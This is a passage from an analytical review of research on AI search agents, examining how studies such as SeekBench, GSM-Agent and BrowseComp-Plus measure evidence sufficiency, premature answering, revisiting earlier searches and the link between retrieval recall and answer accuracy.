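Agents' answers are more often right when they have good evidence. The trained agents in SeekBench were right in 31.6% of the answers they gave with good search results and 8.4% of those without supporting evidence. But Shao and colleagues removed questions that agents got right without searching. They also removed questions on which an agent scored full marks for a speculative answer while GPT-4.1-mini declined to answer and explained why. One of these was "Who developed the CPU?", where an agent could score by naming John von Neumann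 although the search results credited no single developer. Both filters remove right answers that rest on weak evidence, so without them the 8.4% would probably be higher and the gap smaller.

The 31.6% is also surprisingly low, since it means about two-thirds of the answers were wrong even when the evidence was judged clear and sufficient. A 7-billion-parameter model will misread some pages, but the definition of "sufficient" is probably also part of the reason.

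### Two figures for early answers

The 2025 preprint gives two different figures for how often trained agents answered overconfidently before reaching sufficient evidence. Shao and colleagues report 76.5% of trajectories in a passage on the timing of answers, but 35.3% in their table.

Unless one of the two percentages is a mistake, they must have different denominators, so they can't both be shares of all runs. A run ends when the agent answers, so the runs in which it answered before getting any good results are the same runs that never had good results.

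The 76.5% accompanies a plot that divides runs by whether good evidence had appeared. It probably covers only the runs in which good evidence never appeared, making it P(answer | no good results) in the formula above. The arithmetic is at least consistent with this reading. If 35.3% of all runs are overconfident and agents answer in 76.5% of the runs without good results, then 35.3 / 76.5 = 46% of runs had no good results. The other 54% had good results. Agents left 8.5% of all runs unanswered despite having good results, so they answered about 84% of the runs with good results. The two answer rates are close, which fits the plot's main finding that agents answer at much the same times whether or not they have seen good evidence.

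The figure could also be a share of the answered runs. Then the agents would have answered only 46% of the time, and their answers would have to be nearly perfect to average about 38% for word overlap with the reference answers. That fits badly with an accuracy of 31.6% on good evidence.

The abstract of the ICLR version of Shao and colleagues' SeekBench paper contains neither figure. The figure to use for the share of all runs that ended in an early answer is 35.3%, since its definition is explicit. Quoting 76.5% instead would more than double that share.

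### Rating results against the query

The definition of evidence state refers to "the query", which in the judge's prompt means the agent's search query. GPT-4.1-mini receives that query and the documents it returned, but not the user's question or anything the agent found earlier. It then judges whether the results probably answer the question implied by the query.

This makes little difference for a question with one part, because the query is nearly the same as the question. Three of the seven question sets consist of one-part questions. Questions in the other four need several facts, which an agent usually searches for one at a time.

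In the Ellerby run, for example, turn 2 scored 2 because the query asked for the length of Mill Bridge and the results gave it, although two more lengths were missing. SeekBench would therefore not count the run as overconfident, even though the agent answered without finding Weir Bridge. Two of the three "errors" in the run's calibration error were sensible decisions to look for the next bridge. If the judge had instead rated everything found so far against the whole question, the states would have been 0, 1, 1 and 1. The run would then have counted as overconfident, and its calibration error would have been 0.25, all of it from the answer.

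The opposite mistake is also possible. An agent might search for "the lengths of Ellerby's footbridges" three times, moving to the next page each time and finding one bridge per page. Each page is insufficient for that query, so no turn reaches state 2, but the three pages together answer the question. The first mistake will be more common with agents that split questions into parts, so SeekBench's early-answer rates are probably too low for multi-part questions. The size of the error is unknown and can't be measured without rerunning the judge.

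*HALT* (2026) avoids both mistakes by checking the evidence against a list of the claims that an answer depends on, one for each step of the question. After each search, a small model compares all the evidence so far with each claim, and the agent stops searching once every claim has a match. The check is only as good as this list, and it worked best with claims from the benchmark's own supporting facts.

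An agent can have good evidence for everything it writes and still have found nothing on one of the question's steps. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026), a study of multi-step science questions, separately measures local support (the share of an agent's sentences that some retrieved passage supports) and coverage (the share of the question's steps on which the agent found anything). Among runs with the weakest local support, accuracy was 30.6% when coverage was below 80% and 66.7% when it was higher. Among runs with the strongest local support, accuracy was 66.5% and 85.9%, respectively.

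SeekBench's other limit is that its agents use a small, 7-billion-parameter model, while far stronger models now do this work. Evidence about the stronger models comes from different tasks. In *DOGBENCH*, Liu, Silva and colleagues (2026) had seven agents, including some running Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, update software documentation. They audited 1,267 of the edits and the trajectories behind them. In 33.1% of cases the agent had stopped before finding decisive evidence and filled the gap with a plausible assumption. Only 6.1% contained fabricated content. Early stopping evidently isn't confined to small models, though the 33.1% figure isn't comparable with SeekBench's 35.3% because these agents were reading code, not searching a document collection.

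### Error rates of automatic judges

Much of the work on automatic sufficiency judges follows *Sufficient Context* (2024), which tested several methods on 115 hand-labelled pairs of a question and a set of passages. Checking whether the correct answer appears anywhere in the passages did surprisingly well, but this requires knowing the answer in advance. A rater that sees only the question and the passages can be used on new questions.

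A judge can err in two directions, and the balance between them affects any rate it produces. *S2G-RAG* (2026) reports both for its judge on HotpotQA, a set of multi-fact questions about Wikipedia. The judge wrongly accepted insufficient evidence at a rate of 6.44% and wrongly rejected sufficient evidence at a rate of 31.60%. That is a reasonable balance for a system that uses the judge to decide whether to keep searching, because it rarely lets an early answer through. It would be a poor balance for measuring how often agents answer early. Suppose an agent's evidence was really insufficient in 20% of its answers. The judge would flag

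0.20 × 0.9356 + 0.80 × 0.3160 = 0.44

or 44% of them, more than twice the true rate. With both error rates in hand, a researcher can reverse the calculation:

true rate = (flagged rate − 0.316) / (0.9356 − 0.316)

This correction works only if the error rates are the same on the new data. SeekBench reports agreement as kappas, which don't separate the two kinds of error, so the correction can't be applied to its 35.3%.

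Error rates change with the number of steps in the question. In *IterCOMP* (2026), models judged whether a question was answerable from the evidence supplied. With complete evidence, Mistral-7B was right for 92% of two-step questions but only 78.5% of four-step ones. With part of the evidence missing, all the models improved as the questions got longer. GPT-4o's accuracy varied much less with question length. A judge that is more inclined to label evidence insufficient on longer questions would produce both trends and make agents look more premature on hard questions than they are.

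A judge's own knowledge biases it in the opposite direction. If it already knows that the capital of Australia is Canberra, it may not notice that the passages never mention this. *Knowing What's Missing* (2025) addresses this by first asking GPT-4o each question with no passages and discarding those it gets right. This removes many questions, and it will remove more with stronger judges because they will know more of the answers.

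Judges also miss single gaps in otherwise relevant evidence. *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (2026) gives the example of a question that compares two dates when the evidence contains only one. Because everything retrieved is on topic, a judge relying on an overall impression can easily call the evidence sufficient. The paper's method, Certify, lists the separate requirements and checks each one. On three sets of multi-fact questions, Certify was more accurate than sufficiency judges in their default configurations. On identical evidence, it only matched the labels of a fast commercial model, but did so without an extra model call. Checking a list of requirements therefore isn't necessarily more accurate than using a good overall judge, but it does show which fact is missing.

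*SURE-RAG* (2026) also judges sufficiency over the whole set of passages. A model scores each passage as supporting, refuting or neutral towards a claim, and a second stage combines the scores into a verdict on the answer. The method reached a macro-F1 of 0.9075, an accuracy-like score that weights the three possible verdicts equally. The test cases were artificial, made for instance by deleting one required fact, and failures in real searches are less uniform.

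Checks on real trajectories are scarcer and small. For *EG-GRPO* (2026), people reviewed 67 claims from ten search trajectories and found that the judge was right about whether the evidence supported them 91.0% of the time. The six mistakes are too few to show whether the judge errs more in one direction. *AuthTrace* (2026) used larger samples, checking 1,000 judgments for each of two measures of evidence, and found agreement of 91.2% and 88.4%. However, a single annotator marked whether they agreed with the model's verdict, which tends to produce more agreement than labelling from scratch.

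*FORT-Searcher* (2026) more strictly tested a narrower flag, which marks runs where the agent proposes the correct answer before any search result supports it. Three annotators read 200 runs in random order without knowing which were flagged. They found the behaviour in 89% of the flagged runs and 3% of the others. The flag works well partly because it checks for a known correct answer, so it can't detect an agent that stops early and gets the answer wrong.

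Judging evidence generally seems harder than judging answers. In *EVIDENT* (2026), which studies agents that operate software through a graphical interface, people and model judges rarely disagreed about whether the agent had completed the task, but they disagreed more often about whether it had seen the evidence for its claims, especially when that evidence was visual. A judge's accuracy in marking answers is therefore only a weak reason to trust its judgment of whether the evidence was sufficient.

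### When a judge is preferable to a gold list

A judge is the better choice when many documents contain the same fact and the list names only some of them. For questions asked in conversations, *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) used a model to judge whether the sets of five results that contained no listed document were sufficient anyway. The judge accepted 28% of these sets from a simple keyword search and 72% from a stronger method that combines several rankings. Correcting for the judge's leniency lowered these figures only to 25% and 70%. Some of the sets contained a near-verbatim copy of a listed document under another identifier, which can be detected without a judge. A separate model given the accepted sets answered correctly about two-thirds of the time.

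Judging against a partial list of relevant documents overestimates how often evidence is missing, and the error grows as the search tool improves. An agent with a strong search tool could appear to answer prematurely more often than one with a weak tool because it finds relevant documents that aren't on the list.

Some questions have no fixed set of documents that an agent must find. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) asks agents whether the scientific literature supports a claim, and one more study can make a clear answer disputed. Its judge scores the whole body of evidence from 0 to 1, using features such as the papers' relevance and whether they support or contradict the claim.

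The gold list is better when each document holds a fact that appears nowhere else, as in GSM-Agent, provided that the question needs all of them. It is also better when sufficiency depends on what exists outside the results. A judge who reads the records for Mill Bridge and Station Bridge can't know that Ellerby has a third footbridge, so the two records look sufficient to answer "which is the longest?". Questions that contain "all", "how many" or "the most" have this problem, and a more capable judge doesn't solve it unless told how many items to expect.

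Where a partial list of the needed documents exists, researchers can use both the list and a judge. The list can identify the runs that found every listed document, so the judge needs to read only the other runs and check whether an unlisted document supplied the missing fact. The judge should see the whole question and everything the agent retrieved before it answered. People who haven't seen the judge's verdicts should also assess a sample of the runs it judged, and researchers should count separately how often the judge wrongly calls evidence sufficient and how often it wrongly calls it insufficient.

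## Returning to earlier searches and its relation to accuracy

An agent that is missing a document can try a new topic, stay on the current one, or return to a topic it searched earlier with a differently worded query. Zhu and colleagues call the last of these a revisit and consider it an important skill. They found that the more accurate models on GSM-Agent revisited more often. The correlation is strong, but agents that search for longer also have more chances to revisit. Experiments that pushed agents to revisit don't clearly show that doing so made them more accurate.

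### The reasoning graph

Zhu and colleagues divide the GSM-Agent collection into 250 clusters to decide what counts as the same topic. They use K-means, which places a chosen number of centre points among the document embeddings and assigns each document to the nearest one. A cluster holds about 129 documents on average. One cluster consists of grocery receipts, another of fruit counts and a third of youth sports statistics. Each cluster is a node in what they call the agentic reasoning graph.

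They then place every search at a node. If *q* is the embedding of the query and *c*ₖ is the centre of cluster *k*, the node for step *t* is

*p*ₜ = the *k* that minimises ‖*q* − *c*ₖ‖

A request for the next page stays at the node of the step before it. The run becomes a path of nodes, and each step gets one of three labels:

- **Exploration:** the run has never been at this node. The first search always counts as exploration.
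- **Exploitation:** the node is the same as in the previous step.
- **Revisit:** the run has been at this node before, but was somewhere else in the previous step.

The revisit ratio is the share of steps that are revisits. A short path for the Ellerby question shows how the labels work, with one node for bridges and one for council papers.

| Step | Query | Node | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Ellerby footbridge length" | Bridges | Exploration |
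| 2 | Next page | Bridges | Exploitation |
| 3 | "Ellerby council survey" | Council papers | Exploration |
| 4 | "Weir Bridge span" | Bridges | Revisit |
| 5 | "Weir footbridge metres" | Bridges | Exploitation |
| 6 | "Ellerby works department report" | Council papers | Revisit |

Two of the six steps are revisits, so the revisit ratio is one third. In steps 4 and 5, the agent rewords an earlier search about bridges, but only step 4 is a revisit, because the agent had left the topic before that step. The labels also don't depend on the search results, so step 4 is a revisit whether the search returns the Weir Bridge record or the same five documents as step 1.

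### Revisits in one long run

o3's search for how much more Kelly paid than Becky, which took 35 rounds to find six documents about apples, includes two useful revisits. In round 3, o3 searched for "Kelly Becky May 1990 pay ledger". That query falls at node 204, which holds financial records, including Becky's discount record, but the search missed it. Round 4 went to a different node. In round 5, o3 returned to node 204 with "Becky May 1990 pay" and found the record. Zhu and colleagues blame the word "ledger" for the earlier miss. The second query also dropped Kelly's name, so the run doesn't show which change mattered.

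Something similar happened at node 9, which holds customer purchases. o3 searched there in rounds 15 and 20 without finding a gold document. It searched there again in round 31, using the query "Kelly coupon May 1990", and found Kelly's discount record and order slip.

Only 2 of o3's 20 revisits found gold documents, three in total, and 2 of its 14 explorations found the other three. Those two explorations did depend on a revisit, though, because the documents in round 31 showed that o3 should be looking for fruit. The remaining 2 of the 36 rounds were exploitations. These counts correct two published labels that depart from the definition, which class round 12 as exploration although o3 had already been at that node, and a next-page request in round 27 as a revisit.

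### Revisit ratios and accuracy

The table shows the results under the standard prompt. The last column covers only the runs that reached at least three different nodes.

| Model | Accuracy | Search rounds | Revisit ratio | Revisit ratio, three or more nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 68% | 13.3 | 24.6% | 29.9% |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 10.0 | 16.8% | 26.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 7.4 | 16.2% | 22.9% |
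| Grok-4 | 53% | 7.2 | 17.8% | 22.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | 2.9 | 7.3% | 14.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 37% | 5.4 | 11.6% | 19.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25% | 1.9 | 2.5% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 1.9 | 0.6% | 9.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20% | 2.1 | 2.6% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19% | 0.9 | 0.0% | – |
| Qwen3-235B | 19% | 1.1 | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 13% | 2.1 | 4.3% | 8.5% |

Zhu and colleagues report that accuracy correlates strongly with the revisit ratio, weakly with the exploration ratio and negatively with the exploitation ratio. They plot these relationships without giving coefficients, but the figures in the table give a correlation of about 0.94 between accuracy and the revisit ratio. However, accuracy correlates just as strongly with the number of search rounds (0.95). Because the revisit ratio and the number of rounds also correlate with each other (0.97), twelve models are too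 few to separate their relationships with accuracy.

Part of the link between revisits and run length is mechanical. An agent has to search one topic, leave it and come back, so neither of the first two steps can be a revisit. A run of *T* steps can therefore have a revisit ratio of at most

(*T* − 2) / *T*

This is zero for a run of two steps, one third for three steps and 80% for ten. GPT-4o averages 1.9 rounds, so many of its runs were too short to return to an earlier search.

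The last column of the table includes only runs that reached three nodes. Among these runs, o3's revisit ratio is about three times GPT-4o's, compared with 40 times over all runs. The correlation with accuracy is still about 0.95, so weak models stopping after one search doesn't fully explain the pattern.

Restricting the comparison to runs with three or more nodes doesn't fully remove the effect of length, because o3's runs in that group were probably still longer than GPT-4o's. Some of the restricted figures also rest on very few runs. About 2% of all GPT-4o runs contained a revisit, as did two-thirds of its runs with three or more nodes, so at most about 3% of its runs, or roughly nine out of 300, can have reached three nodes.

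A better test would compare runs of equal length by the same model on the same question, but the published figures are averages for each model. Even if revisits correlated with accuracy in that test, they might not cause it. An agent that detects missing information will often return to an earlier topic and will also be less likely to answer too soon, so the same ability could explain both the revisits and the accuracy.

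### Pushing agents to revisit

Zhu and colleagues also tried to change how agents search, which is more informative than comparing models. They added a thinking tool, an exploration tool and a revisit tool. The thinking tool copies the model's own preceding text, which makes the model pause to reason. The other two run an ordinary search, so any benefit has to come from their instructions. To use the revisit tool, the agent names the earlier topic, explains why it makes sense to return to it now and writes a new query. The prompt recommends this when, for example, new information shows that an earlier query was too broad, too narrow or off target.

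The prompts for the tools also include advice that the agent ask itself after every search what it has found and what is missing. The standard prompt lacks this advice, so comparing a tool with the standard prompt tests the tool and the advice together. Zhu and colleagues' chain-of-thought prompt is a fairer comparison because it includes much the same advice without an extra tool.

The table compares these prompts and tools with forced continuation, the repeated prompting to go on searching.

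| Model and setting | Search rounds | Search-complete rate | Revisit ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-235B** | | | | |
| Standard prompt | 1.1 | 19% | 0.4% | 19% |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | 2.9 | 30% | 3.4% | 31% |
| Thinking tool | 1.9 | 28% | 1.9% | 38% |
| Exploration tool | 4.2 | 32% | 7.7% | 42% |
| Revisit tool | 4.0 | 37% | 10.4% | 46% |
| Forced continuation | 2.4 | 41% | 0.3% | 37% |
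| **Kimi K2** | | | | |
| Standard prompt | 5.4 | 24% | 11.6% | 37% |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | 6.7 | 28% | 11.9% | 46% |
| Thinking tool | 5.2 | 29% | 11.4% | 46% |
| Revisit tool | 7.0 | 31% | 14.9% | 46% |
| Exploration and revisit tools | 6.4 | 32% | 11.9% | 46% |
| Forced continuation | 24.8 | 44% | 31.6% | 40% |
| **Llama 4 Scout** | | | | |
| Standard prompt | 2.1 | 9% | 4.3% | 13% |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | 2.2 | 11% | 6.0% | 18% |
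| Exploration and revisit tools | 2.5 | 15% | 5.8% | 19% |
| Forced continuation | 21.5 | 20% | 35.1% | 26% |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | | | | |
| Standard prompt | 2.1 | 17% | 2.6% | 20% |
| Forced continuation | 6.2 | 32% | 7.5% | 13% |

Qwen3-235B provides the best evidence for the revisit tool. Its accuracy was 46% with the tool and 31% with the chain-of-thought prompt, and its revisit ratio tripled. But the exploration tool did nearly as well, and the thinking tool raised accuracy to 38% with fewer revisits than the chain-of-thought prompt. For Kimi K2, the revisit tool increased the revisit ratio by three points, but accuracy was no higher than with the chain-of-thought prompt.

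DeepSeek-V3 is a counterexample. With the exploration and revisit tools together, its accuracy rose from 19% to 42%, but its revisit ratio was zero both before and after, so revisits as Zhu and colleagues measure them can't have caused the improvement. It did explore slightly more, reaching an average of 1.4 nodes instead of 1.0. It also followed the required answer format in 91% of tasks instead of 82%, which may explain some of the gain. The revisit tool could also have led it to reword a query without leaving the topic, which counts as exploitation in the graph.

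Revisits can also rise while accuracy falls. The few-shot prompt, the longer one with a worked example, lowered GPT-5's accuracy by ten points but raised its revisit ratio from 16.8% to 20.4%. The ratio also rose among runs that reached three nodes, from 26.4% to 29.7%, so very short runs don't explain the increase. The prompt raised the revisit ratio for eleven of the twelve models. Among those eleven, accuracy rose for five and fell for six, although some of the changes are small enough to be noise.

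In their own analysis of changes, however, Zhu and colleagues found a strong correlation between the change in each model's revisit ratio and the change in its accuracy, across all the added tools and prompts. A plot in their appendix shows that changes in the exploration ratio also correlate with accuracy, while changes in the exploitation ratio correlate negatively. Because the three ratios add up to 100%, an agent that spends fewer steps on its current topic must explore or revisit more. The plots are therefore consistent with the simpler explanation that agents do better when they don't get stuck on one topic.

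Forced continuation had mixed results. Kimi K2 revisited nearly three times as often and completed 44% of its searches instead of 24%, but its accuracy rose by only three points. Maverick also completed many more searches, but its accuracy fell. Scout's accuracy doubled, a larger gain than it got from any of the tools. Qwen3-235B mostly responded to the prompts by answering again, making about 3.4 attempts to answer per task but only 2.4 searches. Zhu and colleagues conclude that encouraging revisits works better than just adding rounds, which fits the results for Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2 but not Scout.

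They also conclude that GPT-5 gains much more from additional rounds than the open models do. They didn't force GPT-5 to continue, so its gains aren't directly comparable with those of the open models. Instead, they took its ordinary runs and calculated how many would count as correct at each number of rounds. A run counts as correct at round *n* if the agent had answered correctly by then, or if it had found every gold document by then and answered correctly later. The curve shows when GPT-5's own searches succeeded, but not what would happen if it had to continue past the point where it would normally stop.

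### Whether rewording helps

In BrowseComp-Plus, Liu, Zhu and colleagues found that agents tend to be more accurate when they retrieve more of the evidence, so returning to an earlier topic should help mainly when it turns up something new. The revisit ratio doesn't measure whether it does. Shao and colleagues come closer in SeekBench by tracking what happens in a run after it gets poor search results.

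They say that a run recovers at the first turn where its results are clear and sufficient (an evidence state of 2) or where it gives a correct answer. The evidence recovery function is the share of runs that have recovered by a given turn:

ERF(*t*) = (runs that recovered by turn *t*) / (all runs)

ASearcher, which gave the best answers overall, recovered fastest, and DeepResearcher recovered slowest of the trained agents. The printed formula doesn't specify when the correct answer has to appear, so a run with a correct final answer would count as recovered from its first turn. Shao and colleagues presumably mean the turn on which the agent answers.

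They also compared types of query. A refined query adjusts the previous one using new information. A follow-up query asks a further question that isn't a direct refinement. A repeat query is the same as the previous one. Refined and follow-up queries led to the fastest recovery, while repeats barely helped.

Many runs end before they recover, so Shao and colleagues use a method from medical statistics, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, to avoid treating those runs as if they had continued without success. Suppose ten runs have poor results. Four recover on the next turn and two others end. Of the four that continue, one recovers on the turn after that. The estimated share still without good results is

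6/10 × 3/4 = 45%

Counting all ten runs would give 50%, because two runs that never had a second chance would count as failures. The estimate instead assumes that the runs that ended would have recovered at the same rate as the rest. That is doubtful, because an agent may decide to stop based on how well its search is going.

Repeated queries almost unavoidably do poorly, since a search tool with a fixed collection normally returns the same documents for the same words. The advantage of follow-up queries is harder to interpret because SeekBench's judge evaluates only the latest query. An agent that fails to find Weir Bridge and then searches for the length of Mill Bridge would count as having recovered. The judge that labels the queries is also given only the current query and the one before it, so it can't identify a return to a topic from ten turns earlier. The comparison supports rewording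 a failed search, but it provides little evidence about revisits in Zhu and colleagues' sense.

Follow-up searches can find documents that the first search would not have shown. In *ScholarCatalyst*, follow-ups added few gold papers overall, but one found a paper that the search tool had ranked below the top 100 for the original query.

### When new queries return old documents

A new query can return results the agent has already seen. *ITER* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 26,482 runs by Tongyi-DeepResearch, a search agent from Alibaba that saw ten results per search. On average, 7.6 of the ten results were new in a run's second search, 6.6 in the third, and only 3.9 from the eighth search on.

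Queries from the same run were similar. The average cosine similarity between the embeddings of consecutive queries was 0.66, on a scale where identical texts score 1. It was 0.58 for other pairs from the same run and 0.24 for queries from different runs. About 55% of the documents the agent had opened appeared again in the results of a later search, and 44% of those reappearances were in first place, where they took the position of a document the agent hadn't seen.

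An agent can benefit from going back to a search result it ignored. In a separate experiment, the search tool filled its main list with new documents and listed earlier ones separately. Chen, Wang and colleagues looked at the runs that ended in a correct answer and counted the useful documents that the agent opened after each search. An earlier search had already returned 26.7% of these documents, but the agent had passed over them the first time. Going back to an earlier result may not require a new query.

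The main proposal is to leave the agent unchanged and give it a new search tool, ITER, which uses the user's question, the agent's latest reasoning and its earlier queries along with the current query. ITER is trained to rank useful new documents above those the agent has already read and found useful. On BrowseComp-Plus, Tongyi-DeepResearch found 66% of the supporting documents with ITER and 60% with LRAT, an earlier tool that uses only the current query. Its accuracy was 49.2% with ITER and 43.7% with LRAT, and it made about 40 tool calls with each.

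Removing the penalty for already-read documents from ITER's training reduced accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus to 43.5%, eliminating the gain. Removing it made no difference on a second set of questions based on Wikipedia. The same agent did better when its later queries led to documents it hadn't read, so the search tool caused some of its unproductive searches, at least on BrowseComp-Plus.

### Runs that get stuck

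Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval*, describe agents that keep searching without covering the question. Their benchmark, BRIGHT-PRO, has 739 questions from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. For each question, experts listed the separate points a good answer needs, 3.7 on average, and marked documents for each point. The researchers then read 175 runs by an agent based on GPT-5-mini.

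Zhao and colleagues report two recurring patterns but don't say how common each one is. They call the first "aspect tunnel vision". In one run, the question had two parts, both about a set of climate data, and the agent wrote seven different queries, all about the same part. In a run that showed the second pattern, the agent made twelve searches with five results each. Those 60 results contained only 28 different documents, and the agent never reached the two most important points.

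The reasoning graph could easily be misleading about runs like these. If all seven queries about the climate data mapped to one node, the graph would correctly show an agent staying in one place. But if they alternated between two neighbouring nodes, five of the seven steps would count as revisits. The run would have a revisit ratio of 71%, far above o3's average, even though it contained nothing on half of the question.

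BRIGHT-PRO also shows that a longer search can be a sign of poor search results. GPT-5-mini made 5.1 searches per question with the best search tool and 7.1 with one of the weakest. A separate model rated the answers slightly higher with the better tool, 4.43 out of 5 compared with 4.35. Across the models in GSM-Agent, longer runs go with higher accuracy, but in this comparison, which uses a single model, answers from the longer runs were rated slightly lower.

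### Recording why an agent went back

To distinguish useful returns from useless ones, a graph needs to record what each query was based on. In *SearchAtlas*, Sang, Li and colleagues (2026) built such a graph, with every query as a separate node. It links an earlier search to a later query if the query uses a fact from that search's results or responds to its failure. In the Ellerby path, the council survey in step 3 might mention Weir Bridge. SearchAtlas would then link step 3 to step 4, because the survey supplied the name for the new query. The GSM-Agent graph shows only that step 4 went back to bridges.

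A program extracts the queries and results, and a language model identifies most of the links. When compared with 100 graphs that people had drawn by hand, its links had an F1 score of 0.86, which combines the share of its links that were right with the share of the human links that it found. Sang and colleagues applied the method to 1,350 runs by five agents. On BrowseComp questions, 39% of Tongyi-DeepResearch's queries drew on more than one earlier source, compared with 8% when they ran the same agent program with the general-purpose model Qwen3-32B.

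They also scored each run on how well its searches supported the answer. The score reflects whether the evidence is connected in a way that suits the question, whether the searches behind the answer cover the question's conditions, and how much the agent relied on memory. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect run by the same agent, the correct run scores higher about 85% of the time. Comparing runs by the same agent avoids the main weakness of GSM-Agent's correlation, which mixes the effect of revisiting with every other difference between models. But the score doesn't reward returning to a topic, so this result links accuracy to using earlier results well rather than to revisiting itself.

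### Exploration and exploitation errors

Researchers have mostly tested newer models on this question in tasks without documents. In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on a grid map. The agent moves one square at a time and sees only where it can go next. Some squares contain tasks, and a task may require the agent to complete others first. The agent has to explore to find the tasks, and sometimes has to return to one it couldn't complete earlier. The tasks have meaningless symbols for names, so the agent can't use general knowledge to guess where anything is.

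Park and colleagues count moves that no sensible strategy would include. Moving away from every useful destination is an error. When there are several useful destinations, an agent could wander back and forth between them while always getting closer to one, so they add a "stale score" for each stretch without progress:

*S* = *c* + *e* + *n*

Here *c* is the number of loops the agent has closed, *e* is the number of times it has used a passage between squares beyond the second use of each, and *n* is the number of visits it has made to squares beyond the second visit to each. A move that raises *S* is an error, so the agent can go back once without error, but further returns without progress count against it. For example, walking down a corridor from A to B to C and back to A doesn't raise *S*, because the agent has used each passage twice and visited no square more than twice. If it then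 steps to B again, it uses that passage for the third time and visits B for the third time, so *S* rises by 2.

An error counts as an exploration error if the agent should have been looking for new squares, as an exploitation error if it should have been going to a known task, and as both if either would have been reasonable. Across the models, success was closely related to exploration errors (*R*² = 0.947) and almost unrelated to exploitation errors (*R*² = 0.006). Here, *R*² is the share of the variation in success explained by a straight line fitted to the logarithm of the error rate.

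This doesn't directly contradict Zhu and colleagues. An agent on the grid must find the tasks to finish, so exploration is essential by design. The squares also stay the same when the agent returns, whereas a reworded query at the same node of a document collection can retrieve different documents. "Exploitation" also has a different meaning, since going back to a known task that is now possible counts as exploitation on the grid, but the nearest equivalent in GSM-Agent is a revisit. The study does offer a better way to count returns, because its measure depends on whether the agent has made any progress since its last visit.

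In *Explore or Confirm?* (2026), agents use a limited number of noisy measurements to find the best of many candidates in a simulated laboratory task. Three of the five models remeasured the same candidates too often, while GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. The paper tested whether the three models were losing track of their earlier measurements, didn't know where to look next, or had run out of new candidates to try. Giving the models a list of ten untried candidates reduced the repeated measurements. Almost all of the resulting gain came from finding better candidates rather than from choosing better among those already measured.

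## Whether finding more evidence makes answers right

Agents that find more of the evidence tend to answer more questions correctly. But finding more evidence won't necessarily improve a given agent's answers, because the agent may be able to answer correctly without it or may not use a document it has found.

### Recall, search count and context

In August 2026, Liu, Zhu and colleagues compared six agents on all 830 questions of BrowseComp-Plus. Every agent ran in the same program with the same search tool, so differences in what they found came from their own queries. About half of the benchmark's gold documents, called answer documents here, contain the final answer.

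| Model | Accuracy | Answer documents found | Median searches | Median final context (thousand tokens) | Runs without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 78.7% | 14 | 52 | 9.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 78.2% | 22 | 68 | 16.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 75.4% | 21 | 72 | 0.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 55.2% | 63.0% | 19 | 66 | 1.3% |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch | 52.2% | 64.2% | 30 | 84 | 38.0% |
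| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 52.0% | 33 | 86 | 12.8% |

Liu and colleagues also measured recall of all the gold documents after 25 searches. For runs that ended sooner, they used the final recall. Across the six agents, this recall correlated with accuracy at 0.99, while the average size of the final context (the text the agent had accumulated by the end) correlated with accuracy at only 0.16. Agents that searched in more turns tended to be less accurate, with a rank correlation of −0.77.

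Resampling the questions gave ranges of 0.96 to 1.00 for recall and −0.06 to 0.35 for context, so the contrast doesn't depend on a few questions. But it could still be different with six other agents.

In GSM-Agent, accuracy rose with the number of search rounds. Its weakest models made only one or two searches, whereas every agent in this comparison had a median of at least 14. Additional searches probably matter most when an agent has made very few.

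In these long runs, 78% to 94% of searches, depending on the agent, retrieved no new gold document. Runs that ended with a wrong answer or none were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as correct ones, but they found their last new gold document only 0.6 to 6.7 searches later than correct runs did. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents search longer because they are failing to find the answer, which would explain the negative correlation.

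One question asked for a state bird, with clues about the state's capital, its population growth and its border with a region of a neighbouring country. GLM 5.1 treated the border clue as allowing a state outside the US, settled on Uttarakhand in India and answered with a Himalayan bird. Kimi K2.6 checked one US state after another until Idaho fitted the clues, and correctly answered mountain bluebird. The two models made almost the same number of searches, 38 for GLM 5.1 and 37 for Kimi K2.6.

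The pattern also appeared on the open web, where four of the agents answered 200 BrowseComp questions. A language model judged whether each run had gathered enough facts. The share of runs that had enough correlated with accuracy at 0.99, compared with 0.12 for the number of tool calls. Four agents are too few for a precise estimate, and the result depends on the language model's judgments.

### The estimate for a 20-search limit

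Liu and colleagues estimate that agents limited to 20 searches would keep 86.3% to 92.4% of their accuracy, and that agents limited to 40 would keep 97.0% to 99.8%. These are shares of each agent's own score, so an agent that scored 70% and kept 86% of that would score about 60%.

They didn't rerun the agents with a limit. Instead, they took the finished runs and counted those that would pass a test. Let *A* be the answer documents for a question, *R*₂₀ the documents retrieved in the first 20 searches and *R* all the documents retrieved in the run. A question counts towards the capped accuracy if

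the final answer was right, and either *R*₂₀ ∩ *A* ≠ ∅ or *R* ∩ *A* = ∅

The agent therefore needs to retrieve only one answer document by search 20. It doesn't need the other answer documents, or any of the gold documents that support the question's other clues. A correct run that never retrieved an answer document also counts.

One document may not be enough to answer a question, even if it contains the right answer. In the Ellerby question, the record for Station Bridge contains the right answer. Suppose an agent finds that record in its second search, finds the records for the other two bridges in searches 25 and 30, and then answers correctly. The estimate would count this run as unharmed by the 20-search limit, although the agent would have known only one of the three lengths at that point.

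The estimate also assumes that an agent stopped at search 20 would have given the same answer it eventually gave. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a real limit may reduce accuracy further. They treat runs that never found an answer document as safe to stop at search 20, but an agent could have worked out the answer from other documents it found later.

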